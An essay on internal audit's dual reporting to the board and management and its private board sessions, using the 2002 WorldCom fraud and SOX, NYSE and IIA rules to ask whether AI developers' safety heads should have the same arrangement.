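# Internal Audit's Dual Reporting and Private Board Sessions as a Model for AI Safety Heads

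## Two reporting lines and meetings without executives

Internal audit is the team inside a company that checks whether its risk management, controls and governance work, and reports the result to the board of directors. In many large companies, the head of that team, the chief audit executive, has two bosses. The directors, usually through their audit committee, approve the team's mandate and plan of work, and must consent to the hiring or removal of its head. An executive, often the chief executive, handles expenses, leave and office space. The profession calls this dual reporting. The directors also meet the chief audit executive regularly with no other executives in the room.

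A company could apply both practices outside accounting, to a chief risk officer, a head of product safety or a privacy officer, and an AI developer could apply them to the person who leads the safety of its models. Whether that would help depends on the purpose of the practices and on the kind of work the person does.

### What directors know, and who tells them

A board has the formal power to replace the chief executive, refuse a partnership or reorganise how the company handles risk, but its weak point is information. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, a study of how AI companies could divide up responsibility for risk, Jonas Schuett (2022) points out that outside directors work part-time and depend heavily on executives for information. So the people the board oversees also write its briefing papers, set its agenda and answer its questions.

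Executives can leave a board unaware of a safety problem without lying. Suppose an AI developer has promised to run three safety tests before it releases a model, but its staff have finished only two by launch day. The executive in charge thinks the third is a formality and truthfully tells the board that the launch went well. The directors can't ask about the third test unless they already know about it, and they can't easily tell a company with no problem from one whose executives haven't mentioned it.

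Schuett concludes that directors need an independent ally inside the company. The ally should be an insider because outsiders often lack context and see only a snapshot, and should be independent because an ally who needs the chief executive's permission to speak is of little use. These requirements are in tension, since anyone inside the company is somebody's employee.

### What internal auditors do

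Internal audit works in a cycle. The chief audit executive ranks the company's activities by risk, drafts a plan of what to examine and takes it to the board. For each item, the auditors settle the criteria, meaning what a law, a contract or the company's own rules require, and then collect evidence of what actually happens. A gap between the two is a finding. If company rules require two signatures on every payment above $50,000, the auditors might check 200 such payments, find 14 with only one signature, ask why, and report the gap and how much they think it matters. Later they check whether the managers have fixed it.

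This gives the board assurance. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's main standard-setting body, defines assurance in its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) as a statement meant to raise confidence in an activity after someone has compared the activity with established criteria. Internal auditors also give advice, for instance on the design of a new process, but they are not supposed to run the process afterwards.

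People often confuse internal auditors with the external auditor, the accounting firm that examines a company's annual accounts. According to the IIA's *About the profession frequently asked questions*, an older text, the external auditor stands outside the organisation, looks back over a closed period and gives a yearly opinion on the financial statements. Internal auditors belong to the organisation, work all year round and cover non-financial matters as well. The difference matters for AI because an opinion on the accounts would give a developer's directors almost no information about whether anyone had tested a model properly.

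*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) clears up a second confusion, between an internal audit and an internal audit function. Outside corporate governance, "internal audit" often means any audit that a company's own staff carry out. An AI developer whose engineers test their own model for bias has done an internal audit in that sense. It may still have no internal audit function, which is a specific team that evaluates how well the company manages risk, is separate from senior management, and answers to the board.

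### Who approves what

That place on the chart is the attempt to reconcile "inside" with "independent". Functional reporting is the line to the board and covers the substance of the job. Administrative reporting is the line to an executive and covers the daily running of the office. Under the IIA's 2024 Standards the division looks roughly like this:

| Matter | Board (functional line) | Management (administrative line) |
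| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandate | Approves | Gives its views |
| Work plan | Approves | Gives its views on risks and priorities |
| Budget | Approves | Handles the budgeting routine |
| Appointment | Authorises | Gives its views |
| Removal | Authorises | Gives its views |
| Pay | Gives its views | Decides, after asking the board |
| Expenses | No regular part | Approves |

The reasons for most of these rows are easy to infer. An executive who could remove items from the audit plan could keep auditors out of their own department. An executive with sole power to dismiss the chief audit executive could do the same by threat, without changing the plan. Executive control over expenses and leave seems harmless by comparison, and part-time directors are poorly placed to handle such matters.

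Pay is the exception. An executive who sets the auditor's bonus has power over the auditor, and the board's opinion reduces that power only a little. The IIA's older text is stricter and has the board or audit committee approve the chief audit executive's evaluation and compensation as well as appointment and removal. A company that copies the arrangement for another officer therefore has to choose between the two versions, and the choice probably matters more than its place near the bottom of the table suggests.

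The administrative line is kept partly for convenience, but the IIA also argues that a place near the top of management gives the chief audit executive access to senior executives and the standing to challenge them. Managers might stop including an officer who reported only to the board. For the same reason, the IIA recommends that the administrative line run to the chief executive. It also describes the problem with reporting to someone lower down. A chief audit executive who reports to the chief financial officer, and has to audit a treasury department that reports to the same person, is examining the boss's own work.

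The opposite arrangement, with a line to management and none to the board, has a weakness that is harder to notice. The IIA observes that it can appear to work well while a company is prosperous and has nothing to hide. It breaks down when a serious problem needs to bypass the executives, because by then they have influence over the audit plan, the scope of each audit and the wording of the report. Good years are therefore not evidence that the reporting line is sound. Dual reporting is also newer and less universal than textbooks might suggest. In the IIA's own 2004 survey, 70 percent of chief audit executives reported to the audit committee, up from 53 percent a year earlier.

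### The private session

A reporting line on a chart doesn't by itself produce frank conversation. If the chief executive sits in on every meeting at which the chief audit executive speaks, the directors will hear only what the audit executive is willing to say in front of the boss. A private session avoids this because directors meet an officer or auditor with no other executives present. The IIA recommends at least one a year and regards one a quarter as leading practice, often straight after a scheduled board meeting. Typical subjects, according to its older text, are whether anyone is restricting the auditors' scope, worries about a particular senior executive, and anything else either side wants to raise.

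The term "executive session" can be confusing here. *Executive Sessions* (2024), a primer from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), uses it to mean a meeting at which directors talk among themselves with few or no managers present. The purpose is similar to that of a private session with the chief audit executive, but such a meeting may include no officer at all, so a board can hold many executive sessions without ever hearing from its chief audit executive alone.

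Holding these meetings regularly matters as much as holding them in private. If an auditor has to ask to see the directors alone, the chief executive hears of the request and wonders what it is about, and the directors arrive expecting a scandal. An auditor with proof of fraud will probably ask anyway. But an auditor with a half-formed worry, such as a manager who is slow to hand over records, has good reason to wait for stronger evidence, and by then the problem may be hard to fix. If the meeting happens every quarter regardless, the auditor doesn't have to request it, and no one can take it as a sign of an accusation.

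The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) relied on this reasoning when it revised its governance rules in 2002. The NYSE's *Corporate Accountability and Listing Standards Committee* (2002) proposed that directors meet regularly without management, on a fixed schedule partly to prevent "any negative inference" when a meeting was called. That passage concerns directors talking among themselves, but the same reasoning applies to sessions with an officer. The NYSE committee also proposed that internal auditors meet separately with the audit committee at least once a quarter, because these meetings might reveal more problems than joint ones. It cited no data for this judgment.

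Even when a private session is scheduled, its length can signal trouble. Robert Rock, in *Executive sessions and CEO anxiety*, quotes a chief executive who judged how much trouble he was in by how long the directors met without him. Five minutes meant that he was fine, and after 45 he was "really nervous". A chief executive could time an auditor's private session in the same way. Fixing the session's length, and using the full time even when there is little to discuss, would presumably weaken this signal.

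Executives can fairly complain about private sessions that are handled badly. *Use and Abuse of Executive Sessions*, an American Hospital Association article for hospital boards, reports that directors weakened trust between board and management when they unexpectedly sent the chief executive out and never reported back. In a 2011 memo, the law firm Wachtell Lipton made a broader objection, blaming the exchange's rule on directors' sessions for "an unintended dual-board structure" at a significant number of companies. That objection has less force here, because half an hour with an auditor is far from being a second board. The hospital example is closer, and the IIA addresses it by saying that the chief audit executive should tell senior management about private discussions with the board unless that would be inappropriate, as when the subject is a senior executive's own misconduct.

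Audit committees already commonly met without management by 2006. In a small poll that year on TheCorporateCounsel.net, *Survey Results*, 56 of 81 respondents said that their audit committee did so at every committee meeting, and another 11 said once a quarter. The question didn't cover who else attended, so the figures don't show how often an internal auditor was present.

### The three lines

Internal audit is one of several groups that deal with risk in a large company. The usual way to sort these groups is the IIA's Three Lines Model, which the IIA reissued in July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. The lines are roles, and an AI developer might fill them as follows.

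- **First line:** a team that trains a new model. It does the risky work and owns the risk, so it has to control who can use the unfinished model and stop the training run if something looks wrong.
- **Second line:** a team that sets and monitors safeguards. It might write the rule that a model with a certain dangerous capability needs certain protections, help the training team comply, and object when the team falls short.
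- **Third line:** a team that checks whether the first two did what they claimed. It might pull the test records, compare the version that staff tested with the version that customers received, and look for thresholds that moved after the scores came in.

The second and third lines are easy to confuse because both look critically at other people's work. The second line is part of management and shares responsibility for controlling the risk. The third line gives assurance and advice but takes on no management responsibility and makes no management decisions, according to Mims's (2026) summary of the new version in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*. The IIA (2025) makes the same distinction in a one-page chart, which shows internal audit as directly accountable to the governing body and independent of management.

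Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in which 75 percent said their organisation followed the model. He also looked for good studies of whether it reduces risk and found none. Critics complain that the second line is often too close to the people who earn the profits, lacks the skill to challenge them, and fails to notice that it sees only what the first line chooses to show. The last weakness is the same information problem that directors have.

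### Where safety heads fit

"Safety head" here means the most senior person at an AI developer whose main job is the safety of its models, whatever their title. The job has no standard description, but a safety head typically leads the staff who test models for dangerous capabilities, helps write the developer's safety framework (its published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards), and advises on or decides whether the safeguards are good enough for release. Some also run the research that produces the safeguards.

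Most of this is second-line work, and building the safeguards is arguably first-line. Schuett wrote in 2022 that technical safety teams could take on second-line duties, but he advised against it and added that such teams rarely saw themselves as responsible for risk management. That part of his account is out of date, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since published safety frameworks that someone has to apply.

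Dual reporting and private sessions, however, developed around the third line, and auditors have strict rules against self-review, which means judging work they did, designed or approved themselves. The IIA's list of things internal auditors should never do in risk management includes deciding how much risk the company will accept, choosing the response to a risk, and carrying out that response. That list comes close to describing a safety head's ordinary work. Under the IIA's Standards, even a chief audit executive who takes on other duties temporarily must leave assurance over that area to an independent third party until 12 months after the duties end. By that rule, a safety head who approved a safeguard in March could not give the board assurance about it in June.

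The arrangement can still help safety heads. A private session is useful whenever an officer knows something the directors don't and would hesitate to say it in front of the chief executive. A safety head who thinks a release is coming too soon is in that position, whoever designed the safeguards. There is some precedent, since Schuett describes a chief risk officer, a second-line post, who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The danger is that directors who hear regularly and privately from their safety head come to believe that someone independent has checked the safeguards, when they have only heard from the person who chose them. So the question for every officer outside internal audit who has had, or might have, a line to the board is how much of the arrangement still works when the officer is also responsible for what the board is asking about.

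## WorldCom, 2002: auditors who reported to the finance chief

In June 2002 the internal auditors of WorldCom, an American telephone and internet company with more than $30 billion in yearly revenue, exposed one of the largest accounting frauds in history. They reported in most respects to Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, who was directing the fraud. The case is awkward to learn from because the auditors succeeded even though their reporting line was about as bad as it could be. It could be taken as a warning about such reporting lines, or as evidence that good auditors can succeed despite them.

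The fullest account is *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), written by three directors who joined WorldCom's board after the fraud came out. It draws on internal emails and on interviews with staff, including Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit. Cooper's version of events comes through this report. In July 2002 a U.S. House committee agreed, at the Justice Department's request, not to call her as a witness. Sullivan, the controller David Myers and the former chief executive Bernard Ebbers gave the directors no interviews, so the report's account of what Sullivan said in private that June comes from the people he was trying to stop.

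### An expense booked as an asset

WorldCom paid other companies to carry calls and data over their networks, and these "line costs" made up about half its expenses. A company deducts a running cost like this from profit in the year it arises, but spreads the cost of a long-lived asset, such as a cable, over the years it uses the asset. Suppose a firm takes in $100 million and spends $105 million on running costs, for a loss of $5 million. If its accountants record $20 million of that spending as an asset with a ten-year life, only $2 million of it counts against this year's profit, and the loss becomes a profit of $13 million, even though the firm spent the same amount of cash.

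Between the first quarter of 2001 and the first quarter of 2002, WorldCom's accountants did this with about $3.5 billion of line costs. In the last of those quarters, an $818 million entry turned a pre-tax loss of $578 million into a profit of $240 million.

WorldCom first disclosed improper transfers of $3.852 billion in June 2002. By March 2003, Beresford and colleagues had counted $9.25 billion of improper entries going back to 1999, including entries that inflated revenue or released reserves to make results look better. Richard Breeden, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), was by then monitoring the company for a federal court. In *Restoring Trust*, Breeden (2003) estimated that income had been overstated by at least $11 billion, and warned that the final figure could be much higher because the company was still revising its accounts.

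### Cooper's two lines

On paper, Cooper's department had much of what the IIA recommends. The audit committee's duties included reviewing internal audit's reports, discussing the accounts and controls with the auditors without management present, and agreeing to the appointment or dismissal of the department's head. Someone from internal audit attended every committee meeting, and the directors received lists of planned, current and finished audits beforehand.

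But the committee met only three to five times a year, usually for about an hour, and it also had to cover the financial statements and the external auditor, Arthur Andersen. Private talks with Cooper can't have taken up much of that time. According to Beresford and colleagues, the committee looked over the list of audits but had little to do with setting priorities or following up on problems. Management strongly influenced what the department examined, and Sullivan was, for many purposes, the department's boss.

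Until early 2002 Cooper's team mainly did operational audits, which covered matters such as field spending and cash management, and left the financial statements to Andersen. One reason was to avoid duplicating Andersen's work, which was reasonable, and many companies divide the work in a similar way. An employee told investigators that the auditors also didn't want to be seen digging in Sullivan's "backyard" while they reported to him. Either way, nobody inside the company was independently checking the part of the books that Sullivan controlled.

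Executives also limited what the auditors could see. In 1999, when Cooper asked for a revenue report for a project she was doing for Ebbers, Sullivan told a subordinate not to give her "the total picture". In July 2001 Myers learned that internal audit had begun reviewing line costs. He told the employee who ran security for the accounting system to keep the auditors out of the area where headquarters made its adjustments, and the employee did so.

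The auditors came close to the fraud in 2001. In August they gave notice of an audit of capital spending, meaning spending on long-lived assets, and Sullivan wrote to Myers that he didn't want a comprehensive one. In December the department that tracked this spending sent them a chart that attributed $2.3 billion, about a third of the company's capital spending so far that year, to "Corporate". The division that ran the entire network had spent $2.9 billion. Glyn Smith, an audit manager, emailed to ask what kinds of projects made up the corporate figure, just so that he could answer if someone asked. The investigators never established what reply he got. The final audit report gave the corporate figure as $174 million, with a footnote saying that this excluded, among other things, "line costs".

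### From the first question to the announcement

In March 2002, the SEC sent the company a letter of inquiry. Ebbers resigned in April, and the accounting firm KPMG replaced Andersen. Meanwhile, Cooper and Sullivan were fighting over a different audit, in which her team had concluded that the wireless business was setting aside far too little for unpaid bills. Cooper told the investigators that Sullivan screamed at her and said she might know how to run an audit but didn't know how to run a business.

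In late May her team brought forward a follow-up to the capital spending audit and widened it to include some of the accounting. Witnesses disagree about why. On 29 May the auditors asked Sanjeev Sethi, who worked in the department that had produced the chart, why the company's internal reports on capital spending didn't match. He told them that part of the difference was "prepaid capacity", a term they had apparently never heard, and that it came to about $800 million a quarter. On 4 and 5 June Myers questioned the point of the audit in emails to Cooper.

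About a week later Cooper mentioned the audit to Sullivan, who explained that prepaid capacity was line costs booked as assets. He asked her to wait until the third quarter and then to examine only the second quarter's figures, because management had things to "clean up" first. Sullivan had indicated that he meant to include the false assets in a large restructuring charge later in 2002, so an audit on his terms would have begun after much of the evidence had been hidden in what looked like an ordinary write-off. Cooper's team carried on, and Gene Morse, another audit manager, got into the system that held the company's journal entries. He quickly found the first of the false entries, which were very large and in round numbers.

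By then Cooper had bypassed Sullivan and told Max Bobbitt, who chaired the audit committee, and Farrell Malone, the KPMG partner in charge, about the entries. She also told Bobbitt that Sullivan was resisting the audit. Beresford and colleagues give no date for this but place it early in the audit. Both men encouraged her to continue but wanted more information before they took the matter to the full committee.

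She got it on 17 June, when she and Smith went from one finance office to the next. Betty Vinson, who had made one of the entries, told them she didn't know what it was for. Her superior, Buford Yates, claimed not to know what prepaid capacity was and sent them to Myers. Myers first asked whether they had spoken to Sullivan, because he had understood that the audit was postponed. Then he admitted that he had no support for the entries and would not create any.

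Malone heard the same from Myers the next day, and on 19 June he told Sullivan that the audit committee had to know. On the morning of 20 June Sullivan met Bobbitt in Washington and asked for the rest of the week to look for other costs that the company should have booked as assets. Bobbitt refused to delay telling the committee, which met later that day at KPMG's offices. Sullivan argued that the costs belonged in future years, when the matching revenue would arrive. This seemed reasonable to some of the directors who weren't accountants, and some thought KPMG didn't understand the industry well enough. The committee gave Sullivan until Monday, 24 June, to document his case.

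After that meeting Bobbitt spoke to Myers, a subordinate, with no other executive in the room. Myers apologised and acknowledged that no accounting firm would accept the entries. Bobbitt then asked one question about 2000, before the line-cost entries began, and Myers told him of more than $2 billion in released reserves, a separate part of the misstatement.

On 24 June KPMG rejected Sullivan's theory in front of the committee, and Andersen, by telephone, withdrew its opinion on the 2001 accounts. Sullivan declined to resign, and the board dismissed him. WorldCom announced the misstatement on 25 June and filed for bankruptcy less than a month later.

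### What the bad line cost

Reporting to the finance chief most visibly limited what internal audit examined. For years the department stayed away from financial matters, where it turned out to be most useful. When it began to examine them, in late 2001 and early 2002, two of its first audits, on wireless bad debts and capital spending, found serious problems.

That also caused delay. Between December 2001, when the auditors had the $2.3 billion on a chart, and June 2002, WorldCom's accountants booked two more rounds of false entries worth about $1.7 billion. It's hard to say how much of this delay the reporting line caused. The chart was background material for an operational audit, and Smith might have let the matter drop whoever his department reported to. But the department chose an operational audit partly because of the reporting line, which may also be why he asked his question so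 mildly.

Breeden is harsher about the auditors than the three directors are. He writes that internal audit "failed the shareholders badly", that the discovery came far too late, and that the department had too few staff, and too little training and experience, for a company of that size. He is right that it was understaffed. A benchmarking study that the audit committee saw in May 2002 put WorldCom at 3,111 employees per auditor, against 1,639 at comparable companies. His point about skill is less convincing, because finding the entries took so little of it. In May 2002 Robert Pierson, a director on the operations side, received full access to the accounting system for an unrelated project, and within minutes he saw entries that "jumped off the page". Morse was similarly quick once he could look. The auditors had mostly lacked access and permission, both of which were controlled by the people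 they should have been auditing.

The reporting line probably did the most harm by discouraging other employees from taking their concerns to the auditors. By the middle of 2001 accountants in several departments were sharing their doubts about the entries, and by early 2002 some were refusing to make them. Yet as far as the investigators could find, nobody took a concern about the accounts to internal audit before April 2002. Staff in the department that kept the company's property records said they had nowhere to go, because they understood that internal audit reported to Sullivan. Another employee thought that approaching the auditors would put his job at risk. A tip in the summer of 2001 might have exposed the entries about a year earlier. Still, a different reporting line wouldn't have made everyone speak up. People at WorldCom were afraid of their superiors in general, and one senior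 manager had never heard of internal audit.

So the auditors' courage made up for part of the deficit. Cooper's team disregarded a direct request from the executive it reported to, and took its suspicions to a director before it had proof. Such courage was rare at WorldCom. In late May an accounting manager told colleagues, including Myers, that he was leaving because the entries made him uncomfortable. The others there seemed to share his discomfort, but none of them raised it with the auditors, the lawyers or the board.

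Cooper showed courage, but she also needed someone to take her suspicions to, and her reporting line to the board, though weak, helped with that. Her department attended the meetings of Bobbitt's committee, which had a duty to talk to her without management present. An accountant in the property department had neither advantage.

Timing also helped Cooper. Bobbitt was not an obvious ally. Breeden reports that Bobbitt and another director appear to have made the first decision to lend company money to Ebbers, lending that grew to more than $400 million, and that Bobbitt owed much of his wealth to Ebbers's acquisitions. By June 2002, Ebbers had left and a new accounting firm supported Cooper's reading of the entries. Nobody can know how Bobbitt would have received her a year earlier, when Ebbers was in charge and Andersen was vouching for the accounts.

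Andersen's role at WorldCom is a reason not to expect too much of reporting lines alone. Its auditors had no boss at the company and met the audit committee regularly. WorldCom staff repeatedly refused them access to the general ledger, the company's central accounting record, but Beresford and colleagues found no evidence that Andersen ever told the committee about the refusals. Dick Thornburgh, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, also spread the blame widely. The Southeast Missourian's *Reports detail intimidation by top WorldCom execs* quotes him describing a "broad breakdown" of controls, governance and individual responsibility.

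### Breeden's remedy

The company had to adopt each of Breeden's 78 recommendations unless the court excused it. They went beyond the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the stock exchange rules that followed. Breeden split internal audit's reporting line in two. The audit committee would approve the work plan, review the department's risk assessments, and be responsible for the department's independence and competence. The finance chief could request particular projects but could no longer decide what the auditors examined.

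Breeden, however, left the administrative reporting line with the finance chief and defined it broadly, to include budget, staffing levels, promotions, training and the location of staff. The IIA's current Standards, by contrast, have the board approve the budget. Breeden wanted the head of internal audit to work at headquarters near the finance team because he thought that problems often surface in informal conversation and that WorldCom's scattered offices had prevented this.

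Breeden put the safeguards around the finance chief instead. Each year, the audit committee would review the finance chief's performance, outside business, and any payments to or from the company, its suppliers or its customers. The committee would meet at least six times a year, preferably eight, and have its own law firm on call. The full board would meet with the finance chief and the general counsel at least once a year without the chief executive. Breeden also thought the company's new ethics office would matter only once its leader had direct access to the board. But his rules for the audit committee schedule meetings with the general counsel and the external auditors without requiring a private session with the head of internal audit.

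That omission is hard to understand after June 2002, when private conversations with Cooper and Myers gave Bobbitt most of what he needed. Leaving budget and promotions with the finance chief is also risky, since a future finance chief like Sullivan could withhold both without changing the department's work plan. Breeden's choice of executive is easier to defend. If WorldCom had followed the IIA's advice and moved the administrative reporting line to the chief executive, Cooper would have reported to Ebbers, whom Beresford and colleagues call the source of the culture and much of the pressure behind the fraud.

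## The arrangement in stock exchange rules and audit standards

The court required only WorldCom to adopt Breeden's recommendations. For other American companies, the arrangement comes from several texts, none of which requires all of it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in July 2002, gave audit committees more power but placed no requirements on internal audit. The NYSE requires its listed companies to have internal auditors and their audit committees to meet the auditors separately, but it lets the auditors report to any executive. The reporting lines are in the IIA's Global Internal Audit Standards, which took effect in January 2025 and do not bind most directors.

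| Matter | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 301 | NYSE rule 303A.07 | Nasdaq's own rules | IIA Standards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company has internal audit | No rule | Required, within a year of listing | No rule | Taken for granted |
| Audit head reports to the board | No rule | No rule | No rule | Asked of the board |
| Board consents to the audit head's hiring and removal | No rule | No rule | No rule | Asked of the board |
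| Directors meet internal auditors without management | No rule | Required, "periodically" | No rule | Asked of the board |
| Employees can complain anonymously to the audit committee | Required, for accounting and auditing | Same, through section 301 | Same, through section 301 | No rule |

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the external auditor

In Section 301, Congress told the SEC to bar stock exchanges from listing any company whose audit committee did not meet certain conditions, which the SEC set out in 2003 in its Rule 10A-3. The committee's members must be independent, which among other things means they take no consulting fees from the company. The committee, rather than the finance chief, appoints, pays and oversees the external auditor. It can hire its own lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense. It must also have a procedure for handling complaints about accounting and auditing,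 including anonymous ones from employees. The NYSE (2003) applied these conditions to foreign companies too, though it excused them from most of its other governance rules.

Congress thus moved the external auditor's reporting line from executives to directors, but left the internal auditor's wherever each company had put it. A finance chief could still run internal audit after the Act passed, as Sullivan had at WorldCom. The complaints procedure would have been more useful there, because it lets an ordinary accountant reach directors without going through internal audit. But the procedure covers only complaints about accounting and auditing, so section 301 gives an engineer who thinks a product is dangerous no right to tell the audit committee.

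### New York Stock Exchange rule 303A.07

The NYSE filed its new governance rules in August 2002, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2003), and the SEC approved the final version in November 2003. Rule 303A.07 imposes a duty that Congress had not: "Each listed company must have an internal audit function." This function gives management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of risk management and internal control. A company may hire an outside firm to do this, as long as it isn't the firm that audits the accounts, so a company can comply without employing a chief audit executive.

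Under the NYSE's *Text of the Proposed Rule Changes*, which dates from a 2013 amendment, the audit committee must also "meet separately, periodically" with management, with the internal auditors and with the external auditors. The commentary gives one reason, that these sessions may be "more productive than joint sessions in surfacing issues". The exchange's committee had argued much the same in 2002, and the exchange added no evidence for it afterwards. The 2002 committee wanted separate meetings at least once a quarter, but the exchange required them only "periodically", which an audit committee that sees its internal auditors alone once a year could probably claim to do.

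Giving management a separate session is sensible because it makes the auditors' session look routine and lets the directors ask each group the same question and compare the answers.

The committee has few other duties towards internal audit. Its charter must cover oversight of internal audit's performance, and the committee must raise any problems with that performance with the full board. Under the rule's commentary, it should also discuss the internal auditors' responsibilities, budget and staffing, but in a meeting with the external auditor. The rule doesn't specify who hires, pays or dismisses the head of internal audit. WorldCom's committee had more power than this on paper, since Cooper could not be dismissed without its agreement.

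The NYSE makes these duties the sole responsibility of the audit committee, so a board can't satisfy the rule by sending its internal auditors to another committee. Its rules on risk in general are looser. The audit committee must discuss the company's policies on risk, but other bodies can oversee particular risks, and the audit committee then needs to review their work only "in a general manner". So a listed company could have a separate board safety committee that meets privately with the safety head. The internal auditors, including any who check the safety head's work, would still meet privately with the audit committee.

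The 2003 text lets foreign companies follow their home country's practice if they disclose significant differences, and it exempts companies that list only bonds or preferred shares. The NYSE excuses companies controlled by one shareholder or group from having a majority of independent directors, but they still need internal auditors and an independent audit committee that meets with those auditors. A founder with most of the votes can therefore choose the board but can't legally skip the sessions. The exchange relies heavily on self-reporting to enforce these rules. Each year the chief executive certifies that he or she knows of no violation, even though the rule is meant partly to let directors hear things that the chief executive doesn't.

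### Nasdaq, and the dispute over new listings

Nasdaq, the NYSE's main American rival, has no such rule. In early 2013 it proposed one that would have required every listed company to have internal auditors and every audit committee to meet them periodically. Companies complained about the cost, especially for small firms, and Nasdaq withdrew the proposal that May. Section 301 applies to Nasdaq companies as well, so their audit committees control the external auditor and receive complaints, but a Nasdaq company doesn't have to have internal auditors. If an AI developer sold shares to the public, its choice between the two exchanges would therefore determine whether listing rules required it to have them.

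The NYSE has relaxed its internal audit rule for newly listed companies. A company listing through an initial public offering used to need internal auditors from the start, while one moving from another exchange could wait a year. In August 2013 the SEC let the NYSE give IPO companies the same year, as the law firm Davis Polk reported in *NYSE IPO Companies Gain a Transition Period to Meet Internal Audit Requirements* (2013). During that year the audit committee must meet the staff who are setting up internal audit. Those staff may well work for the chief financial officer, so the meeting is a weak substitute for a session with an independent auditor.

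In the summer of 2026 the NYSE asked the SEC to give newly listed companies five years, instead of one, to set up an internal audit function. According to *IPOs* (Dunshee, 2026), the exchange argued that new companies are busy upgrading their accounting systems and hiring staff, and that new directors need time to learn the business before they help design an internal audit team. It also argued that other rules protect investors in the meantime, and that Nasdaq has no such requirement. Richard Chambers, a former head of the IIA, wrote in Accounting Today that the NYSE also had a commercial motive, because its rule probably puts it at a disadvantage in competing for new listings.

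The exchange's other listed protections are weaker than they look. Mondaq's *NYSE Proposes Extending Internal Audit Function Transition Period From One Year* describes one of them as a yearly report from the external auditor on the company's internal quality controls. Under the rule, the report covers the audit firm's own quality controls, so directors can use it to judge whether to trust their accountants but learn almost nothing from it about their own company. Most of the other protections, such as the chief executive's certification of the accounts, concern financial reporting. An internal auditor's job under the NYSE's rule is wider than that, and these protections do little for someone worried about product safety or data security.

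The exchange also gets the order of events wrong, at least in Dunshee's summary. She reports that the exchange claims Sarbanes-Oxley came after the internal audit requirement, and that the requirement is therefore now only a supplement to the Act. The exchange's committee made its first proposal shortly before Congress passed the Act, but the SEC approved the rule more than a year afterward, and the approved text refers to the Act by name. The SEC therefore knew about the Act's protections when it approved the requirement.

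The IIA asked the SEC to reject the proposal. Accounting Today's *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal* reports its main argument, which is that the NYSE counts the external auditor's opinion on a company's financial controls among the protections, but most newly listed companies are already exempt from it for up to five years. In May 2026, the SEC proposed widening the exemption. Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal* explains that a company would have to be public for 60 months, up from 12, before it could fall into the category that needs the opinion. If the SEC approved both changes, a company could trade for five years with neither internal auditors nor an outside opinion on its controls.

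This seems right to me as a matter of arithmetic, but the IIA is hardly neutral.

A longer delay would mean less work for its members, and in 2013 it opposed even the one-year period it now defends. CFO Brew examined more than 100 comment letters for *Auditors oppose NYSE proposal to push back internal-audit timeline*, and internal auditors also seem to have led the opposition in them. Still, the exchange's best point also supports the case against a delay, because a company's controls are likely to fail while it is rebuilding its systems. The SEC appears not to have published a decision by early October 2026.

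### Duties for auditors, conditions for boards

The IIA's Standards cover the reporting lines that the NYSE leaves open. Each standard combines requirements for auditors with advice on how to meet them. In the part on governance, the IIA adds "essential conditions", which are things that the board and senior management should do so that the auditors can work properly. It words them this way because it can set rules for auditors but has no authority over directors.

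Standard 6.3, on support, requires the chief audit executive to give directors and executives the information they need to back the internal audit team. Under its conditions for the board, directors should approve the audit plan and budget, ask both the executives and the auditor whether anyone is restricting the auditors' work, and meet the auditor periodically without senior management. Because the IIA asks this of boards, an auditor whose board never offers a private session hasn't broken the standard.

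Executives should help the auditors get unrestricted access to records and staff. The IIA's *Chief Audit Executive's Guide to Domain III* (2024) suggests telling a reluctant board that executives who restrict access may be worried about a risk and not want the directors to know.

Standard 7.1, on independence, sets conditions for the board that create the audit head's direct reporting line to the board and give directors a say over the audit head's appointment, removal, performance review and pay. The IIA explains that if executives could dismiss the audit head without the board, the reporting line might seem to exist "in form but not substance".

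Standard 7.1 sets stricter duties for the chief audit executive, who must confirm to the board at least once a year that internal audit is independent and report any incident that may have compromised its independence. The internal audit charter, which sets out the team's authority, must state the reporting lines. The executive must also raise any other job, existing or proposed, that could interfere with independent judgment.

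Such jobs are common enough that the IIA has rules for them. If a chief audit executive also runs the company's compliance programme as a permanent job, the charter must describe that job and the safeguards around it. Someone else, such as an outside firm that reports independently to the board, must provide assurance over compliance. The 12-month waiting rule applies only to temporary jobs.

The rule on permanent jobs is the closer comparison for a safety head. If designing or approving safeguards is part of the safety head's normal work, the 12 months never begin. By the IIA's logic, the board would then need assurance from someone else for as long as the safety head held the post, however good the reporting line was.

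Standard 8.1 requires the chief audit executive to give the board the facts about any disagreement with senior management over the scope or findings of an audit, or over anything else that could keep the auditors from doing their job. The directors then decide whether to intervene. They should also agree beforehand on which issues the chief audit executive should bring to them, and how.

This gives the auditor no veto. If executives refuse to pay for more staff, for example, the board can overrule them or accept that the auditors will examine fewer risks. But the duty to report probably protects the auditor a little. Telling the chief executive "I have to take this to the board" is easier than saying "I've decided to", and looks less disloyal.

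The IIA still expects auditors to talk to executives first in most cases. It makes exceptions for sensitive matters involving a senior executive and for attempts by executives to block access. Both exceptions would have covered Cooper's decision to go to Bobbitt about Sullivan. But they depend on the auditor recognising the situation early. If an executive is hiding something, an auditor who follows the normal order warns that executive.

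### When a board declines

A board that rejects one of the conditions may have a good alternative. For example, the audit committee chair may already talk at length with the chief audit executive every month, and the directors may see no need for a formal private session. If the chief audit executive agrees that this is enough, the IIA requires a written record of the reasons and the alternative.

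If the auditor disagrees with the board, the consequences fall mostly on the auditor. When a board lets the finance chief dismiss the chief audit executive without asking the directors, the chief audit executive may conclude that the team can't conform to the Standards. The chief audit executive should then document the board's reasons, share the record with the board and senior management, and make it available to the outside assessor who periodically reviews the team's quality. The IIA doesn't penalize the directors. The NYSE's rule doesn't mention the Standards, so a listed company can comply with the rule even if its internal auditors don't conform to the Standards.

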